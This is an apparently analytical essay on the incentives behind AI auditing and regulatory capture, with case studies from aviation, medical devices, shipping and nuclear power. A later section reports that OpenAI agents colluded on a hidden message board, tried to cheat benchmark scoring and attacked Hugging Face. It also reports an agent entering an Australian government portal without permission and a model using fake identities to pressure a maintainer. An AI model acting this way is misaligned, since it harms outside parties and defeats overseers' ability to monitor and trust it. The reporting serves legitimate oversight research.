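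Vigilant incentives also have weaknesses. If companies are always safe, a superficial regulator keeps its whole payment and makes $1 million more than a thorough one. In the model's simulations, some regulators therefore become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return. If companies are always unsafe, even a thorough regulator loses money, because it misses too many of them to keep its payment.

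A bounty could also tempt regulators to exaggerate what they find. Less formal rewards carry the same risk. An auditor whose reputation depended on how many scandals it had uncovered would have a reason to find more of them but little reason to help a client avoid one.

### How much the model assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. A government that could do this would have little need for private regulators. If it discovered only one missed breach in five, a superficial regulator would keep its payment after 80% of the breaches it missed. By the same arithmetic, the payment would then have to be more than $5 million, instead of $1 million, to make thoroughness worthwhile. A fine for missed breaches, on top of repayment, could achieve the same result more cheaply.

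Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that understands the latest systems and can monitor companies independently. They see regulatory markets as an addition to public monitoring and warn against replacing it with them.

The simulations also have 50 regulators and 50 companies, which learn by copying whoever is doing well. Frontier AI has perhaps five large developers, and they are more likely to plan ahead than to copy. This difference does little to weaken the case against bounties, which also holds for a single regulator that thinks one step ahead. The small numbers are a bigger problem for the researchers' suggestion that a company would struggle to capture many regulators with overlapping duties, because capturing two or three would be easier. The researchers also don't model capture.

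In the model, direct government regulation prevents more unsafe behaviour than private regulators do if both are equally good at catching unsafe companies. The researchers still prefer private regulators because a government would also slow down companies whose risks are worth taking, whereas private regulators stop investing when they can't earn their payment. But they find that this concern matters less once an AI disaster would do enough harm to outsiders. The worst harms from frontier AI would fall mainly on outsiders, so these results weaken the case for preferring private regulators there.

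### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy for an auditor's conflict of interest changes a different part of the opening calculation. The table shows each remedy on its own, with a 5% chance of exposure for all except back-checks.

| Remedy | What changes | Average cost of an honest report | Average cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The client chooses and pays | $3m | $2m |
| Assigned auditor | The client can't dismiss the auditor | $0 | $2m |
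| Pooled fees alone | A fund pays, but the client still chooses | $3m | $2m |
| Back-checks | The chance of exposure rises to 10% | $3m | $4m |
| Rotation, in the final year | The auditor has no renewal to lose | $0 | $2m |
| Auditor liability | A false report also costs $60m in damages | $3m | $5m |

Four of these remedies make honesty pay, at least in this example. Whether they would work for frontier AI is another matter, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and they offered more capacity than the experiment needed. Suppose that AI has five large developers and three auditors able to examine them. (Connecticut's pilot scheme allows up to five verifiers, according to Weil, so three isn't an absurdly low number.)

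Such a small market weakens rotation most. An auditor that has to give up a client after three years can expect to get it back a few years later, so it still has a reason to be lenient. The departing firm also takes its knowledge of the developer's systems with it, and its replacement has to start again. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and its audits were still mostly useless to the regulator. Koivula and Tlaie still favour rotation to stop assessors and developers from growing too close, which is reasonable if someone other than the developer picks the next auditor.

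Auditor liability can work with few auditors, but they need enough money to pay damages. Many AI assessors are small organisations. If a court orders a non-profit with $10 million to pay $60 million, it can lose only the $10 million, so in the table's example a false report costs it $2.5 million on average, and lying is profitable again. Some of the few qualified auditors might also leave the business to avoid liability. Auditors could buy insurance, or insurers could do the verification themselves with their own money at stake, but a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can pay.

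Pooled fees stop a developer from paying its auditor directly, but as the table shows, they achieve little if the developer can still choose its auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would both select and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million.

With only five contributors, the fund might also have to avoid offending them. If each gave $30 million and one withdrew in protest at a bad report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. A levy set by law would solve this. It would also be simpler than the limit *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests on how much an auditor earns from any one client. An auditor whose only clients were the five developers would get at least 20% of its income from one of them.

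Assigning auditors to developers would work even in a market with only two auditors, because the client still couldn't dismiss the one it was given. Making the assignment random would be harder. Many people with the right skills used to work for the developers, and some still hold shares that they can't sell. In a market with three auditors, if one has to stand aside for that reason and another is busy, only one is left to assign. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where a client's business takes time to learn, which would suit frontier AI.

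A developer could also reward an assigned auditor with consulting work, jobs, or in-kind help, such as the credits that OpenAI gave the testing group METR. The law would have to ban or limit these rewards for the assignment to have much effect.

Assessors may depend on developers for access as well as money. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck agrees that this tension is "pretty concerning", but says Redwood Research could survive without official relationships with developers. An assessor that makes its living testing unreleased models probably couldn't. Paying it from a pool wouldn't help if a developer could still shut it out, so an assigned auditor also needs a legal right to see what it has to check.

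### Checking the checkers in a small market

Back-checks seem the most promising remedy for AI auditing, since they need only one other competent organisation. In Gujarat the back-checkers came from outside the market they were checking. If there were only three AI auditors and one checked another, it might go easy on a firm that would be checking its work the next year, or be too harsh on a rival. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute would be a better choice because it doesn't compete for developers' fees.

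A back-check has to be comparable with the original audit. Gujarat's back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large difference was suspicious. But two honest teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack might get different results because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. An auditor would therefore need to save the exact version of the model, the prompts and the scoring method, so that a back-checker could repeat the test before trying anything new. A judgement that a company has a good safety culture would be much harder to repeat.

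There might be only ten major audits a year, but each could contain hundreds of tests. A public body could repeat a random 20% of the tests in every audit, without telling the auditor in advance which ones. It would learn more this way than by repeating two whole audits, and it would very likely catch an auditor that had faked many results. But an auditor that had faked a single crucial result would still go undetected about 80% of the time, so the public body should always repeat the few tests on which a release depends.

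Neither method catches an audit that is honest but too narrow. A back-check could confirm every number in such an audit. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Finally, the government has to act when a back-check goes badly. As under Ball's scheme, officials would hesitate to revoke a licence in such a small market, so the $40 million in the opening illustration might not be at risk. Gujarat's accuracy bonus is easier to use because it doesn't put anyone out of business. In the same proportions, an auditor on a $5 million audit would earn about $5.8 million for accurate work and $3.9 million for the least accurate. That $1.9 million gap is less than the $3 million an auditor expects to lose by offending a client that can dismiss it,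 but it could be enough to keep an assigned auditor honest, because an assigned auditor doesn't face that loss.

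## Which enforcers are captured by the industry they oversee?

Back-checks keep an auditor honest only if the officials who order them want to know the results. An official who hopes to work for a developer one day, or who has come to see risk the way developers do, may prefer not to order them. Capture can therefore defeat the remedies for an auditor's conflict of interest, even at an agency that takes no money from the companies it oversees.

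### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The government's power to coerce could benefit any industry. A subsidy would attract new firms to share it, so established firms often prefer rules that keep competitors out. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 26,000 in 1941 to under 16,000 in 1959, although thousands more applied.

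Voters tolerate rules that favor an industry because fighting any one rule would cost them more than the rule does. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 per American, and were worth about $2.5 billion a year to the industry. If twenty companies shared that gain, each would have $125 million a year at stake and a good reason to hire lobbyists. Stigler also guessed that a concentrated industry can put more resources into lobbying, which is discouraging because frontier AI has about five large developers.

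Stigler offered limited evidence for his theory. One test used American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways hauled freight over long distances (and so competed less with trucks), and where the roads were good. The first two patterns fit the theory, but a regulator who cared only about the public would also have taken road quality into account. Stigler admitted that the results of another test, on occupational licensing, were not robust.

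A critic writing in ProMarket accuses Stigler of overclaiming. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's softer version of Stigler's argument. A rule can improve safety and still favour big companies, as when drug approval requires trials that a large firm can afford more easily than a small one.

Stigler wrote mainly about prices and competition, while an AI safety regulator can fail in the opposite way, by being too lenient with the industry. But his practical advice applies to both failures. Preaching to regulators who serve an industry achieves little, so reformers should change how those regulators are rewarded.

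### Four ways to influence an overseer

Lobbying is the most visible means of capture. A company can lobby a public regulator directly, or lobby the politicians who set the regulator's budget and choose its head. It has less need to lobby a private monitor that it already pays, but it can lobby the officials who license monitors and ask them to tolerate a lenient one.

One worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that no other group can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this pattern in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. This is mildly reassuring about public comments, but companies also talk to officials in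 private and can influence them without citing evidence. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

The prospect of a job at a developer is a less visible influence. An official who earns $150,000 and could earn $600,000 at a developer has a reason not to make enemies there, and so does an auditor's employee who may want the same job. This doesn't always make them lenient, because a developer might want to hire the investigator who understood its systems best, and an ambitious official could get noticed by being thorough. The risk of leniency is greatest when the official is deciding something the future employer will remember, such as whether to block a release.

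Enforcers also depend on the industry for information. Ball points out that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to companies' expertise. Private auditors have the same difficulty. An agency can reduce this dependence by running its own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute does.

A shared outlook is the hardest form of capture to detect because it requires no improper conduct. Bova and colleagues note that people qualified to regulate an industry often have the background and contacts to work in it, which can lead to group-think about its risks. A regulator and a private auditor who both learned the subject at the same three companies could both be sincere and still miss the same risks.

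In AI, experts worry about all of these. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems get attention, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned capture of academic research, nine information management, and seven the deference that comes with the industry's status. These counts show how many experts mentioned each route, but not which route changes the most decisions.

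An agency that distrusts companies may not get independent advice from university researchers either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the industry is also deeply entangled with academic AI research. It calls for particular suspicion when researchers with undisclosed industry ties ask governments to wait for more evidence.

### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

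Governments have often let someone else do their checking, and the results have varied a good deal.

| Case | Who checked | Who paid the checker | Who could check the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the regulator, and the regulator | Boeing paid its employees | The regulator |
| PIP breast implants | A private certifier | The manufacturer | National health authorities |
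| Merchant ships | Private classification societies | The shipowner | The ship's home state and foreign ports |
| US nuclear plants | An industry institute, alongside the regulator | The plants' owners | The regulator, separately inspecting the same plants |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs but lets selected Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet its requirements. Two crashes of the new 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots couldn't recover. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, examined what those employees had known.

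In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013, one agreed with a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, which Boeing feared would lead to extra certification work and pilot training. Another raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but only inside Boeing.

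The employees' position at Boeing helps to explain their silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Staying silent did not always break FAA rules, so the rules required too little.

The committee also blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Career officials described cases in which managers had overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request, including one about protecting the 787 from lightning. The FAA's failure over MCAS could also have had other causes. Boeing withheld information, FAA offices communicated badly with one another, and Hadfield and Clark describe the agency's oversight as grossly underfunded. It is hard to tell from outside whether an agency missed a problem because it lacked money or because it didn't want to look. The cases in which managers overruled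 experts are better evidence of capture, because the experts had already examined the issue.

Congress kept the delegation system but changed the employees' incentives. A 2020 law made it illegal to put undue pressure on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. From 2022, the FAA must also approve the people Boeing selects for the role.

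The FAA tested part of the system more directly. In 2019 it had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished 737 MAX is safe to fly. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued some of these certificates in alternating weeks. Both found similar production quality, so the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all of them again from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

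An AI regulator could copy this test by alternating inspections with a private verifier and comparing their findings. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare the results, and may have taken more care than usual. The test also covered only the last stage of production, while MCAS was a design flaw that even a perfectly built 737 MAX would have had.

### Implants and ships

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required a private certifier to assess its quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and didn't examine the business records that might have shown what PIP was buying. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, several hundred thousand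 women had the implants.

Weak checks were probably more to blame for this than capture, since PIP deceived TÜV as well as its customers. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, though they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced visits at least once every five years and tightened its supervision of certifiers. But manufacturers can still choose their certifier. When reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a badly designed hip implant in 2012, they found certifiers willing to approve it.

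Shipowners pay private classification societies to inspect their ships, and many countries also rely on these societies to enforce international safety rules on ships that fly their flag. An owner who dislikes one society's demands can switch to another. The tanker *Erika* had changed societies several times before it broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later held its last society, the Italian firm RINA, partly responsible.

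As a safeguard, foreign ports also inspect ships and can detain unsafe ones. The inspectors work for the port's government, so shipowners can't choose them or offer to renew their contracts. European ports share their results and use the records of a ship's flag and classification society to decide which ships to inspect most. A lenient society therefore exposes its own clients to more inspections, which gives it a reason to be stricter. Ball hopes the threat of losing a licence would have a similar effect on AI verifiers.

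Port inspectors had boarded the *Erika* in the years before it sank, but they can't find all the corrosion inside a loaded tanker during a short visit. After the disaster, the EU tightened port inspections and its control of classification societies, and it can now fine a society or withdraw its recognition. The major societies have also agreed that an owner can't escape overdue repairs by switching between them.

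### Why nuclear operators checked one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best case for letting an industry inspect itself. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and they pay for it. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives hear their plants' ratings in front of their peers.

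Companies that fund their own inspector would normally want a lenient one. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear operators didn't because another serious accident at any plant could have closed them all. The operators also share the cost of accidents, since federal law makes all of them contribute when damage from one plant exceeds its own liability cover. Their mutual insurer uses INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

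INPO also had a strong public regulator behind it. For years INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, but peer pressure alone had little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

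American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed to this improvement. After Three Mile Island, the commission wrote stricter rules and stationed inspectors at the plants, and operators gained experience. Changes of ownership also helped. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in the plants' operating performance. Output is also a better measure of reliability than of meltdown risk.

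The system had at least one serious failure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught it. The commission's staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run several weeks longer. Its inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision.

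Frontier developers have less reason to discipline one another than nuclear utilities had. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so a utility lost no customers by helping another run its plant safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and are racing to build better models. They share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, as Ball notes, but they don't have to pay for one another's disasters. A compulsory mutual insurer like the one Trout proposes would give them a reason to discipline one another, though it would still need a regulator able to shut down a model.

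### Moving between AI companies and their overseers

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the conditions that make AI hard to oversee, such as fast innovation and a few companies that know more than their regulators, also make its oversight prone to capture. These conditions produce a small community of experts who keep changing employers.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's AI law, illustrates how small the AI policy field is. Six of its 18 writers and advisers had changed employers by the time it came out in November 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a writer, had gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI. Michael Chen had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under the law. Two others had joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and one had joined the Ada Lovelace Institute,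 a British research body.

People also move from developers to their overseers, as Jade Leung did when joining the UK's institute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI before Barnes founded the testing group METR and Christiano founded the research centre it grew out of. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, according to Hadfield and Clark.

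None of this shows that anyone softened a judgement to favour a past or future employer. The Carnegie report, which itself disclosed the moves, calls for stronger checks on developers. The argument for such moves is that somebody has to understand the technology, and a policy brief from Mila, a Montreal AI institute, suggests that this may require working close to it. The brief also warns that letting companies alone decide what regulators need to know would risk capture. It says secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for another organisation, are useful for building expertise but also risk capture.

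A rule against hiring anyone from a developer would leave an agency with fewer people who know where to look for problems. It makes more sense to have different rules for staff who come from developers and staff who leave to join them. Someone who comes from a developer can stay out of decisions about that company. A team of a hundred can manage this, but an audit firm with six qualified people might have nobody left to send.

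The usual remedy for departures is a waiting period before the new job starts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding a public register of conflicts of interest for auditors. Continuing to pay ten leavers £145,000 each for a year's wait would cost the UK's institute £1.45 million, a small part of its budget. But a leaver with a £500,000 offer would still lose £355,000, and some experts would refuse to join on those terms. A shorter wait, or one that applies only to companies whose models the person tested, would deter fewer of them.

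### Do leading developers want rules that burden rivals?

When a large developer asks for regulation, critics often suspect that it wants to hurt smaller competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how established companies can gain market share by raising their rivals' costs. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent pace of $67 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million a year.

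The charge is plausible for rules that apply to everyone, but less convincing for rules that cover only the largest developers, since a start-up below the threshold pays nothing. Thresholds can still reach smaller companies later, and the EU's computing threshold may do so as more models pass it. Ball also doubts the charge, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for this kind of protection in recent decades.

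Other evidence suggests that weak rules are the bigger risk. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation or regulation with skewed priorities. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was also weaker than the one already in Congress. A developer could want a law that is strict enough to burden newcomers but too lax to slow its own releases. Which companies a bill covers and what it requires of the largest ones are therefore a better test of capture than who supports it.

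Stigler's theory also applies to the auditors. Established audit firms will have an interest in making California's compulsory registry of AI auditors hard to join, and they can argue that strict entry rules protect quality. That may be true, but the rules would also reduce the number of auditors when the market needs more.

### One agency or several monitors?

Ball and other supporters of private verifiers argue that several competing monitors are harder to capture than a single government regulator. New York's car testers and the credit rating agencies are evidence against this, because their customers could shop for leniency.

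Both can be right, depending on how many monitors a developer has to satisfy. Suppose each monitor has a 20% chance of being captured, independently of the others, and an honest monitor wrongly blocks 10% of safe models.

| Arrangement | Chance that a captured monitor can approve a dangerous model | Chance that honest monitors block a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 20% | 10% |
| Three monitors, and the developer needs any one | 49% | 0.1% |
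| Three monitors, and an official assigns one at random | 20% | 10% |
| Three monitors, and the developer needs all three | 0.8% | 27% |

If a developer needs only one approval, adding monitors makes it easier to find a lenient one. If it needs every monitor's approval, adding monitors makes capture much harder but also delays more safe models. Most plans for IVOs let the developer choose one verifier, which is the worst arrangement in the table for preventing capture. Random assignment stops developers from choosing a lenient monitor, but it doesn't make individual monitors harder to capture.

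The 0.8% is too optimistic for AI, because the monitors wouldn't be independent of one another. If all three hired from the same few companies and shared a mistaken belief about some risk, the figure would rise towards 20%. Monitors with different employers, funders and kinds of expertise would therefore be more useful than a larger number of similar ones.

Shipping gets some of the benefit of multiple approvals by letting each port detain a ship that a classification society has passed. Something similar is beginning in AI, where a developer that wants to sell in both Illinois and the EU can't use a friendly official's approval in one to satisfy the other. The three federal bills would preserve this check in the United States by leaving stronger state laws in place, so states could still enforce them if a White House captured or silenced the federal regulator. The added delay might do more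 harm than good for ordinary products, but it seems worthwhile for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, provided the second public body has seen enough evidence to judge when to refuse approval.

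## How much outsiders have been able to see inside AI companies

So far, private evaluators invited in by frontier developers have seen more inside those companies than any other outsiders. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published some of the most detailed accounts. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), donors fund METR and it takes no payment from the companies it examines. METR therefore has no contracts to lose by reporting honestly, but companies could still withdraw its access.

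### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of them attacked Hugging Face instead. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and both organisations published reports on 26 August, according to Fortune (2026).

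METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total.

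They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the specified way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring, and the attack grew out of a joint search for information about how the scoring worked. An auditor who tested one copy of a model at a time would probably have missed this, because the agents did things together that none could have done alone.

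METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the reasoning each agent wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first it had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. From those, METR could learn how the attackers behaved, but not how many other agents used the message board without joining the attack. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The team couldn't have made this check if it had left for good after the first two days.

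The agreement didn't let METR examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents misbehaved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI it could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the attackers, but not the main model. OpenAI had shut that model down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

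On 18 June, eight days before the start of the period OpenAI chose for the investigation, another of its agents entered an Australian government portal without permission. OpenAI gave a technical reason for the start date and may not have known about the Australian breach when it set the terms. An investigator free to choose the dates could at least have asked about earlier incidents.

METR spent roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits on the investigation. Stan (2026) points this out in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, along with METR's use of a model from the same family as the attackers. The money probably mattered little, because METR had just raised commitments of about $71 million and could have paid the bill with less than 1% of them. But METR couldn't have bought everything OpenAI provided. The company also raised the limit on how fast METR could use its models tenfold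 and switched off filters that had been blocking the analysis of hacking records.

The choice of model is a more serious concern. METR had too many records to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often accepted the agents' own accounts of what they had done. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but couldn't rule that out. Checking the work with another developer's model would have helped, though OpenAI would then have had to show its secrets to a competitor's system.

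OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but it also says it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Buck was worried about this dependence on access, which has little to do with free credits.

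### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR had much longer at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Faster research leaves regulators less time to prepare for each new model.

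METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The main published evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

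According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't judge how well METR weighed that evidence. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But withholding them also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, and readers can't tell whether a given passage was dangerous to publish or only commercially valuable.

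Anthropic could also change the terms. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division.

Access was most useful when METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, because METR could compare the public version with a private one. Anthropic's own warning threshold, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, was "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. According to the private version, that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it was plausible that the company did exceed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one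 leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but readers of the public version alone couldn't have known how close the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then, and said publicly that the August report had understated the acceleration.

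In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. In August, Anthropic invited METR back anyway. This is some evidence that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding and keep its access, though one case can't show that criticism is safe.

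On 10 November, five days after METR's reports came out, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. METR's work may have influenced the decision, though the timing alone can't show that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence. METR has no subpoena power, and it couldn't have made Anthropic correct the August report.

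### What governments have seen

Governments have also tested models by invitation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute that later became CAISI examine major new models before and after release. That autumn, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that the American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had released the model to the public four weeks before the report came out.

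Some later tests gave outsiders more access. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the UK institute access to unreleased safeguards and to versions of its models with the protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American centre found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent, which the company said it fixed within one business day. A developer has good reason to welcome expert testing that lets it fix flaws before criminals find them, but less reason to welcome a finding that would delay a release by months.

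Tests before release also miss models that a developer never plans to release, such as the research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

Giving outsiders access carries risks. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, and a government that demands more of it should have to protect what it receives.

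Australia's experience shows how little a government may know without access to AI companies. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, that a research model had entered a restricted statistics portal, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June, twelve weeks earlier. The model had reached both public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

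The public learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach about two weeks after the agency did. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported officials' anger at OpenAI's delay, but emails and text messages described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) show delays in Canberra too. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that by then there was concern about three other government systems.

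Here the government owned the computer that the agent entered but still depended on the developer to tell it what had happened. A strict deadline for reporting incidents would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI discovered the breach. Outsiders would need regular access to a developer's records to find breaches that the developer has missed.

The EU's AI Office can demand such records, but it sent its first formal requests almost four weeks after METR began work at OpenAI. METR also works with public bodies. It gives the AI Office technical assistance and is a partner of the UK institute.

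### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless a private, independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). The summary includes impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75.

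Few audit summaries appeared under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 of them, just under 5%, and only 13 employers had posted the required notice to candidates.

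Wright and colleagues couldn't say how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because a manager makes the final choice, and so publish nothing. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered.

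The penalties are also small. They start at $500 and rise to at most $1,500, although the city can count each day of use as a separate violation. An employer caught after 30 days would owe at most about $44,000. If the chance of being caught were 5%, the expected penalty would be at most about $2,200, probably less than an audit costs.

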